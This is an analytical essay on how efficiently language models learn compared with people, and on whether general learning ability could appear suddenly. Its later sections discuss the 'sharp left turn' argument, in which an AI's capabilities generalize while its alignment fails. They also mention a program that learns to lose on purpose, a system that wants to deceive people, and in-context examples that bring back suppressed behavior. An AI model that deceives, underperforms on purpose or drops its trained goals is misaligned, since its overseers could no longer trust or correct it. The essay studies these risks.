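Before a language model learns anything from a prompt, its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, in a stage called pretraining. The model looks much less efficient if we treat the untrained network as the learner and count pretraining as experience than if we treat the finished model as the learner and pretraining as the source of its priors.

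Chollet adds priors and experience together, but it still matters which of the two a model's training text counts as. His measure of experience grows when a slow learner needs the same information many times, and his measure of priors does not. Suppose two models have ended up with identical knowledge, but one needed a hundred times as much text. The extra text makes that model look much less efficient if it counts as experience, but makes no difference if it counts as priors.

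Chollet also treats some priors as part of intelligence. He thinks a fair test should control for knowledge about the world but not for built-in learning strategies, which are what it is meant to measure. By this standard, facts a model picked up in pretraining would count against it, and a better way of learning would count in its favor. He concedes that the boundary is subjective, because knowledge also makes learning easier. His definition therefore can't settle whether pretraining gives a model a head start or makes it a better learner.

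A different approach is to ask when the training pays for itself. Suppose a million training examples reduce the number needed for each new task from 1,000 to 10. Each task then saves 990 examples, so the training pays for itself after:

1,000,000 ÷ (1,000 − 10) ≈ 1,010 tasks

| New tasks | Total examples with training | Total without training | Average per task with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,001,000 | 100,000 | 10,010 |
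| 1,010 | 1,010,100 | 1,010,000 | about 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,100,000 | 10,000,000 | 110 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 11 |

After 100 tasks, the trained learner has used ten times as many examples as the untrained one, even though it learns each task a hundred times faster. After a million tasks, the examples used in the original training hardly affect the comparison. The result also depends on how many of the new tasks the training helps with. If it helps with only one in ten, it takes about 10,100 tasks to make up for the examples it used.

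Developers can copy a trained network, so one round of training can serve an enormous number of tasks. Someone choosing a system to use today can therefore reasonably ignore the cost of pretraining, but a comparison of learning methods should include it. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* criticizes the ARC leaderboard for comparing systems by cost per puzzle without counting what developers spent on pretraining language models. The 67 cents in its title covers both training and testing.

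### A child and a language model

A child encounters something like tens of millions of words while growing up, and developers train the largest language models on tens of trillions of tokens. A token is a little shorter than a word on average, but the models' training data is still roughly a million times larger.

The figures exaggerate the difference in efficiency, because the two learners don't end up with the same knowledge. No teenager can write in dozens of languages or recall the details of thousands of scientific papers. Children also learn from what they see, touch and try out, which a count of words leaves out. Even so, it is hard to explain a factor of a million entirely by these differences.

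In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads SSI, said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He thinks a 15-year-old knows far less than a model but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. He compared models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that a second student who also does well after practicing for 100 hours will probably have the better career. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever said only that some people have the "it" factor.

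Patel's question matters because the second student may have benefited from years of other learning. If so, the comparison supports the idea that efficiency comes from varied experience. Sutskever's remarks are also an expert's impression rather than a measurement. They predate the models that now solve ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people, though counting actions leaves out the data those models needed beforehand.

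The most obvious thing a count of words might leave out is evolution. Sutskever finds evolution a persuasive explanation for human ability in vision, hearing and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but with eyes and reflexes that evolution has already shaped. Sutskever finds the explanation much less persuasive for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped. Since people learn those well too, he suspects that humans have a better method of learning.

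This argument rules out a prior that evolved for programming, but not a general prior that happens to help with it. For example, the assumption that complicated things have simpler parts could have evolved long before programming existed and still be useful to a programmer.

Whether to include evolution also depends on what we are counting. Chollet points out that evolution passes on information very slowly, and only about features of the world that affect survival and remain stable for a long time. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Neither figure measures how much of the information is relevant to learning, but inherited information is clearly limited.

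The comparison is very different if we count trials, because every life and death among our ancestors was part of the process that produced the genome. Nobody knows how to convert that process into words or tokens. We can compare a child and a model by stored information or by trials, but it would be inconsistent to count every token the model read and only the size of the child's genome. The child starts with much less stored information, but there is no clear answer as to which required more trials.

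### How far practice spreads in people

If training could easily produce a general capacity to learn, people who practiced one demanding activity should get better at others. Psychologists have looked for this effect for more than a century.

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had people practice marking every word that contained both "e" and "s", and tested them on related tasks before and after. In another experiment, people estimated the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They got better at rectangles, but usually improved less on other shapes. One participant's improvement did carry over, apparently because he had noticed that his guesses were too low and corrected for this with every shape. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only where the tasks share identical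 elements. As *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017) explains, this predicts that "near transfer" between similar tasks will be common and "far transfer" between very different ones will be rare.

Later evidence has mostly agreed. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined studies of whether chess lessons, music lessons or memory exercises improve children's other abilities. The benefits were small to moderate, and smaller in better-designed studies. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) reviewed 14 such analyses with almost 22,000 participants. The average far-transfer benefit was 0.12 standard deviations. It fell to zero after correcting for unpublished results and including only studies whose comparison group also did some engaging activity, while near transfer remained. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (2024)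 reaches a similar conclusion about training meant to help athletes.

Most of these studies measured how well people did on a new task, not how quickly they improved at it, which limits what they show about learning efficiency. Thorndike and Woodworth acknowledged this about their own experiments, noting that practice might not raise people's ability at another task but could still help them improve at it faster.

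Zhang, Chopin and colleagues (2021) tested that possibility in *Action video game play facilitates "learning to learn"*. They randomly assigned people to 45 hours of fast action games or slower games, then trained everyone on two new tasks, judging the tilt of a faint striped pattern and keeping track of letters and positions seen several steps earlier. In the larger of two experiments, with 52 people, both groups started at about the same level, but the action players improved faster on both tasks, by about 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations. This resembles the steepening of the learning curves of Harlow's monkeys.

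The result is promising but fragile. The samples were small, and the researchers had to change part of their planned analysis. The action players also expected more benefit than the others, although these expectations didn't significantly predict how fast individuals learned. In *Learning and Transfer*, Bavelier and Green (2024), who both worked on the experiments, say they know of no other long-term training study that has tested the effect directly. They attribute the effect to better control of attention and report little evidence that action games help with reasoning or planning, so even this benefit would be limited in scope.

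None of these studies shows whether people learned their general ability to learn in the first place. Adults and schoolchildren have already had years of varied experience, and a few dozen more hours may add little. Still, the evidence makes it unlikely that intensive practice in one area is a quick way to build a general capacity.

### Overfitting without memorized answers

ARC Prize found a similar pattern in AI systems. A model overfits when it learns details of its training data that don't hold more widely. Keeping test questions secret used to be a good defense against this, since a model can't memorize answers it has never seen. Chollet and colleagues argue in their report on 2025 that this defense has weakened. Models that reason before answering can adapt to tasks somewhat different from those they know, as long as their training covered the broader subject. If the secret puzzles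 closely resemble the public ones, training heavily on the public ones can raise a model's score on the secret ones, even if none have leaked.

This is how they interpret Gemini 3's unprompted use of the ARC color code, though they can't say how much such training raised the scores. The effect is close to the thesis's prediction of efficient learning over a limited range that practice has covered.

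Chollet and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of these models depends on their knowledge in a way that human reasoning does not. They offer good evidence that the models' reasoning depends on their knowledge, but none that human reasoning is different. The transfer studies show that what people gain from practice is also tied to what they practiced, though those studies measured the effects of added training, not the limits of human reasoning as a whole.

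*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* adds that scores dropped when ARC-AGI-2 replaced the first version, and argues that a model with a general ability to reason would have done well on both. But ARC-AGI-2 was also harder, which makes the drop weaker evidence. Models later did well on ARC-AGI-2, then scored below 1 percent on the first ARC-AGI-3 tests before improving again. We would expect models to succeed at one format at a time if they were acquiring separate skills, but a steadily improving general capacity could produce the same pattern if each new test is harder than the last.

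### How to tell a wide skill from a general capacity

A useful test has to measure the whole learning curve. Bavelier and Green point out that if earlier training gives someone an immediate advantage, the curve starts higher, while if it improves learning, the advantage grows with practice. A single average score can't distinguish the two. For a language model, this means recording accuracy as the number of examples increases from zero to one, ten and so on, and comparing the improvement as well as the final score.

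The next step is to vary how closely new tasks resemble those in training while keeping them equally difficult for a learner without that training. If efficiency falls as the resemblance decreases, it is a skill limited to a range of tasks, even if that range is very wide. If it depends on the difficulty of the task and not on the resemblance, it looks more like a general capacity. Goddard and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment when they trained transformers on part of a sphere of tasks and tested them on the rest. Outsiders can't run it properly on commercial models because they don't know what is in the training data.

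Tasks that break a familiar pattern are especially useful for distinguishing a narrow learner from one with a wider capacity to learn. Bavelier and Green describe "negative transfer", in which earlier learning makes someone worse at a new task because its regularities have changed. The ideal learner for 0.9 and 0.1 coins is an extreme case, since it never recovers. A learner with a wider capacity might also start badly, but it should detect that its predictions are failing and recover after a reasonable number of examples.

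Finally, researchers can give existing models new kinds of test. If a model's learning efficiency is general, it should learn well in an unfamiliar format without its developers having to train a successor. Researchers could check this with ARC-AGI-4, ARC Prize's next test, by using models that finished training before anyone outside the foundation had seen its tasks.

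## Could learned efficiency extend suddenly to new domains?

If a model learns efficiently only on a certain range of tasks, that range can widen as developers train larger models on more varied data. It might widen one subject at a time, or a system might begin to learn quickly in many subjects at once. The difference matters for AI safety because developers would have little time to react to a change in many subjects at once. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) mentions the related worry that if scale alone gives language models new abilities, further scaling could produce hazardous ones.

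### Four meanings of "sudden"

People use "sudden" for at least four different things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| What changes abruptly | What researchers compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance during one training run | One network at different times | Kirsch's transformer, whose loss barely moved for 35,000 steps and then dropped |
| Performance as task diversity rises | Networks trained on different numbers of tasks | Raventós's threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks |
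| Performance between model generations | Successive models | The best ARC-AGI-3 score, which rose from 0.5 to 81.2 percent in 2026 |
| Learning in many domains at once | One system's learning curves in unrelated subjects | No clear example |

Sudden jumps during training are well established. Induction heads, for instance, form within a short part of a training run. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes another case, in which Power and colleagues trained a network on modular division, a form of arithmetic with remainders. The network solved its training problems fairly early, and much later its accuracy on unseen problems rose quite sharply from trivial to perfect. But the new ability covered only other modular division problems.

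Thresholds in task diversity also exist, though some are smoother than others, and they can be predictable. *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) describes a simplified model in which researchers can calculate how much data in-context learning needs. In all these experiments, though, the tasks belonged to one family, such as linear functions with different coefficients. Goddard's transformers, for example, began to work on the whole sphere of tasks once training covered enough of it, but every point on that sphere was a linear function.

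Jumps between model generations are easy to find, but their causes are hard to identify because a new model usually differs from the last in size, data and training methods at once, and the software around it may have changed too.

Almost nobody has measured whether models become fast learners in many domains at the same time. The language model trained on invented byte sequences could predict molecules, source code, piano music and speech, so a learned procedure can work in several unrelated domains. But its scores come from the finished network, so they don't show whether it became good at all of these within the same thousand training steps or at widely separated times.

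Induction heads come closest to an example of learned efficiency extending suddenly to new domains. Once they form, prediction should improve wherever text repeats itself, whether in a novel or a computer program. This is a small case of a general procedure becoming available in every domain at once, although copying is a very limited kind of learning.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

Some apparent jumps in ability may reflect the test more than the model. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which large language models have and smaller ones lack, and which nobody could predict by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that such abilities are largely a product of all-or-nothing scoring. ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026) summarizes their argument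 that the underlying quantity is the probability that the model gets each token right, and that measures that vary smoothly with this probability show no jump.

Adding two four-digit numbers is a good example. Suppose the answer has five digits, the model gets each digit right with probability p, and errors are independent. Then:

chance of a completely correct answer = p⁵

average number of wrong digits = 5 × (1 − p)

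| Chance of getting each digit right | Completely correct answers (percent) | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 0 |

The value of p rises by the same amount in each row, and the number of wrong digits falls linearly. But the first increase adds 5 percentage points to the share of correct answers, while the last adds 41. The effect is stronger for longer answers. With 50 digits, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 would raise the share of correct answers from about 0.5 percent to 61 percent.

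This objection doesn't apply to every jump. Olsson and Kirsch both found abrupt changes in the loss, which gives partial credit. A smoother change may still underlie these jumps, as in Gibson's experiments, but a researcher has to look inside the network to see it.

All-or-nothing scores can be the ones that matter. A proof with one wrong step is invalid, and a program that crashes on its last line may be useless. In such cases, Schaeffer's argument makes the jump easier to predict but no less important.

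Even predicting how performance on a particular task will change with scale is often difficult. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reexamined an earlier study and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39 percent of cases. In some of the others, it jumped or got worse with scale. A task with a predictable trend in one experimental setup could show a different trend, or none, in another.

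### Was there a jump in the 2026 games?

The ARC-AGI-3 scores are a natural place to apply Schaeffer's objection. A player has to finish each level to reach the next, and later levels count for more. Suppose a game has six levels, a model has the same chance c of finishing each one it reaches, and it matches the human baseline whenever it succeeds. Its expected score is then:

(c + 2c² + 3c³ + 4c⁴ + 5c⁵ + 6c⁶) ÷ 21

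The scores with the standard harness imply the following values of c. They are only illustrative, because real levels differ in difficulty and models don't always match the baseline.

| Model | Score (percent) | Implied chance of finishing each level (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 47 |
| Opus 5 | 30.2 | 74 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 90 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 95 |

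From Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the implied chance rises by 38 points, while the score rises by about 7. From Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra, the chance rises by about 16 points and the score by more than 32. Much of the underlying improvement may therefore have come before July, even though most of the increase in scores came late in the year.

Scoring can't explain the whole rise, however. Because ARC Prize limits the number of actions, any level a model finishes earns at least 4 percent. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent in total, so it finished levels worth at most an eighth of the available weight. Since a level can earn at most 115 percent, Fable 5.2 must have finished levels worth at least 70 percent of that weight. Models learned to finish far more of the games within about eight months. But this was progress between generations on one kind of game, so it doesn't show that learning improved suddenly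 in other domains.

### The "sharp left turn"

The best-known argument that general competence will arrive suddenly comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes far enough outside its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. Soares thought the AI probably wouldn't need training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without evolution having selected them for rocket engineering.

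Second, Soares expects the methods that kept an AI aligned with the goals its developers intend to fail just as its capabilities leap forward. By analogy, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but it did so by giving them hunger, sexual desire and other drives rather than a wish to have descendants. Once people could reason about reproduction, they invented condoms, which let them satisfy sexual desire without having children. *Sharp Left Turn*, a page on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate took place, defines the term as a case in which capabilities generalize across many domains but the earlier alignment does not.

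Soares illustrates the danger with an imaginary company called OpenMind. The company trains its AI in many games and simulations, where the AI follows instructions, lets designated characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI's capabilities improve far outside the training distribution, and its good behavior turns out to have depended on the training conditions.

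Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, argues that capabilities would generalize better than goals because "reality hits back" at false beliefs. An AI with a wrong theory makes wrong predictions, which training or experience can correct. But nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal, since the AI may have one and still get every prediction right.

A compact, general procedure for learning would support the part of the argument about capabilities. Suppose the shortest way to do well on a wide range of training tasks is to form hypotheses, test them and keep those that work. Gradient descent might then find that procedure, and the procedure would work in biology even if the training tasks all came from physics. Performance could improve in many domains at once, because they would all depend on the same part of the network.

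The experiments partly support this. Kirsch's transformers learned a method that worked on new tasks when there were too many tasks to memorize, and in Wurgaft's account, networks tend to favor shorter solutions early in training. But the general procedures researchers have found are narrow, such as copying after a match or fitting a linear function. Breadth also trades off against speed, because a procedure that assumes little about its subject works in more domains but needs more data in each. Soares's scenario requires a procedure that is both very broad and very fast, or a system that can gather and analyze data quickly enough to make up for a weak prior.

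The scenario also combines several claims that could be true separately. In August 2022, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues distinguished three of them: capabilities will generalize to many domains, the alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this change, and people will be unable to intervene to fix the problem. They treated two other claims as optional, that capabilities will generalize to these domains at the same time and that the change will be abrupt. A gradual change could therefore still be dangerous if alignment failed and nobody corrected it. An abrupt gain in capabilities would not by itself show that alignment must fail.

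### Pope's reply: evolution threw its learning away

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that the human jump had a specific cause that AI training lacks. Most animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and the next generation inherits little more than slightly different genes. Human culture removed this bottleneck by letting each generation build on what the last had learned.

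Pope estimates that cultural knowledge grows roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution can add to the genome, even if culture keeps only one ten-thousandth of what people learn. The estimate assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. On this account, the brain was already learning quickly, and human abilities took off when people found a way to keep what they learned, without any sudden improvement in the brain.

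Unlike evolution, AI developers put most of their computation into training one large network, whose weights keep what it learns. They train new models from scratch, but each uses much more computation than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used only about a ninth as much as the newest, so reusing that work perfectly would add little. Pope also points to MAML, whose inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as its outer loop. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

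Pope allows that progress could be fast if AI systems speed up AI research, or if an AI runs its own experiments and learns from the data faster than human scientists do. He expects such changes to be less abrupt than the human one and to improve abilities mainly where there is new data.

The argument is a convincing criticism of the analogy with evolution, but AI systems may have more unused learning ability than it implies. What a language model learns from its context normally disappears when the context ends, much as an animal's learning disappears when it dies. GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 when OpenAI changed its memory settings is a small example of how a system can do better when it keeps more of what it learns.

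The two bottlenecks may differ enormously in size, though. Developers can already save a model's successful work and train its successors on it, whereas animals can't pass their memories on through their genes. Pope's case depends on the claim that AI has nothing like evolution's billionfold imbalance, and an improvement on 25 small games doesn't refute that claim.

### Byrnes's counterargument: learning without a teacher

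In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope leaves out part of what made human culture work. Besides passing on ideas, people have to select the good ones and repeatedly build further ideas on them.

Byrnes asks readers to imagine locking mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody had given them new data. People 100,000 years ago had roughly the same brains as people today, but their descendants invented science and nuclear weapons without any outside teacher. This kind of open-ended learning could therefore make a system more capable even if its size and architecture stayed the same.

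An AI can already learn this way when something else checks its work. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, could improve at chess by playing against itself because the rules determine who wins. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid. More generally, Pope says, a system can improve on its own if it is better at recognizing good answers than at producing them. It can generate many answers, score them and train on the best.

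Byrnes thinks people have something more flexible, which he calls discernment: the ability, in any subject, to notice whether an idea makes sense. Discernment can improve with practice, even when nobody supplies the right answers. One objection is that fields without clear tests, such as moral philosophy, seem to make little progress. Byrnes grants that this is partly true, but replies that even in experimental science, scientists need good judgment to decide which measurements are worth making and what to learn from them, so counting an AI's experiments would be a poor measure of how much it could discover.

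In January 2025, Byrnes judged that public AI models did not have the full combination to any significant degree. They could criticize ideas, but their conclusions lasted only as long as the context, unless developers used them in later training. He also noted that no AI had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. AI models have since done so. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991. But mathematics has proof checkers, so success there is weaker evidence about economics or law, where no program can check whether an argument is right.

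Byrnes would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years, and he worries that people would waste that time. His position is therefore compatible with fairly smooth progress in the models themselves. The change he expects is that systems will become able to keep learning after their developers stop teaching them.

Most experiments on in-context learning can't test this, because they end after one task or one context. Memory systems such as Hope address accumulation, but their developers supplied the material, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a system could choose what was worth keeping. Byrnes has identified a real gap in the evidence, but that doesn't show that the change will happen or how far it would go.

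### What would smooth scaling show?

If fast learning comes from a hidden procedure that will suddenly start to work, one might expect measurements of in-context learning to look irregular. A reader of a later essay by Soares asked whether "smooth scaling laws" for in-context learning would change his mind. The response quoted a footnote from *A central AI alignment problem*, so it did not answer that specific question.

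In the footnote, Soares wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his view. He might also change his mind if AI systems passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he could not say in advance which ones. He acknowledged that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late, because he expects little further warning. This may describe the danger accurately, but it also makes the prediction very hard to test beforehand.

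Smooth scaling would be informative, but less than the question suggests, partly because a smooth formula can contain a steep rise. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) models how performance changes with the number of examples in the context. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives the correct task a prior probability of one in a million, and each example is ten times as likely under that task as under the alternatives. The probability of the correct task is then about 1 percent after four examples, 9 percent after five, 50 percent after six and 91 percent after seven. The odds grow tenfold with every example, but someone who stopped after four might conclude that the learner would never identify the task.

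Averages can also hide jumps. If learning speeds up suddenly in each of a hundred domains, but at different times, the average speed rises gradually. Such a curve would be evidence against a simultaneous jump in the domains and models already tested, but it wouldn't show whether a particular dangerous ability was about to appear.

Smooth in-context scaling would also not rule out the change Byrnes has in mind. A model could get steadily better at learning within each context while still forgetting everything afterward. If developers then gave it a reliable way to accumulate knowledge, its abilities could grow much faster, and the earlier measurements would not have predicted this. Smooth scaling would count most against a version of Soares's argument in which larger models suddenly acquire a general in-context learner.

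### A measurement that could settle more of the dispute

Researchers could look for a simultaneous change directly by following one model through training. At many closely spaced points, they would save a copy and test how much it learns from examples in each of several domains:

gain in domain d at time t = loss with no examples − loss after k examples

The loss gives partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring can't create a jump. Subtracting the two losses also helps separate learning from knowledge the model already had. But researchers should also report the loss with no examples, because a model that already knows a subject has little left to gain.

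A test would need very different domains, such as invented languages, unfamiliar games and simulated chemistry, and developers would have to keep some of them out of the training data. If the gains in those withheld domains rose at widely different times, the model would probably be acquiring separate skills. If most of them rose together within a short stretch of training, a shared procedure would be the better explanation. Researchers could then look for that procedure and switch it off. If the gains disappeared in all the domains at once, that would be strong evidence that they depended on it.

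Repeating the test across model generations, with the same software around each model, would show whether the onset comes earlier or becomes sharper with scale. Outsiders could do some of this with models whose training data and intermediate versions are public, such as OLMo 2, but frontier models could be tested this way only by the companies that build them.

Byrnes's argument needs a longer test, in which a system would work for weeks in an unfamiliar field with no new human data and choose what to retain. Researchers would regularly measure how quickly it learned new problems in that field. If its learning speed leveled off, accumulation would have a limit, at least for that design. If its learning speed kept rising in fields without automatic grading, that would be close to the open-ended learning he describes.

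### Efficiency and goals

None of these measurements would show what a system is trying to do. Two systems could be equally efficient by Chollet's definition even if one wants to help people and the other wants to deceive them, just as one chess program could learn to lose on purpose as efficiently as another learns to win.

In-context learning can work against a developer's intentions. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* reports that its formulas accurately predicted when examples in the context would bring back behavior that developers had tried to suppress through later training. A plausible explanation is that this training made the behavior less likely before the model saw any examples but did not remove it, so enough examples could outweigh the change. This supports Soares's concern that alignment can be shallow. It doesn't show that alignment fails when learning becomes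 more general, because the examples themselves prompted the unwanted behavior.

Byrnes attributes the opposite view to Pope and Beren Millidge, that alignment may generalize further than capabilities. People often know what they want long before they know how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still be firmly against making one, and an AI that learned such preferences could apply them to abilities it acquired later. Byrnes answers that this works only if the preferences survive as the AI develops new ideas and finds options that nobody considered during training.

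That disagreement is about motivation, and a faster learner could be motivated either way. If an agent in ARC-AGI-3 settles on the wrong goal for a game, its efficiency only helps it reach that goal in fewer moves.
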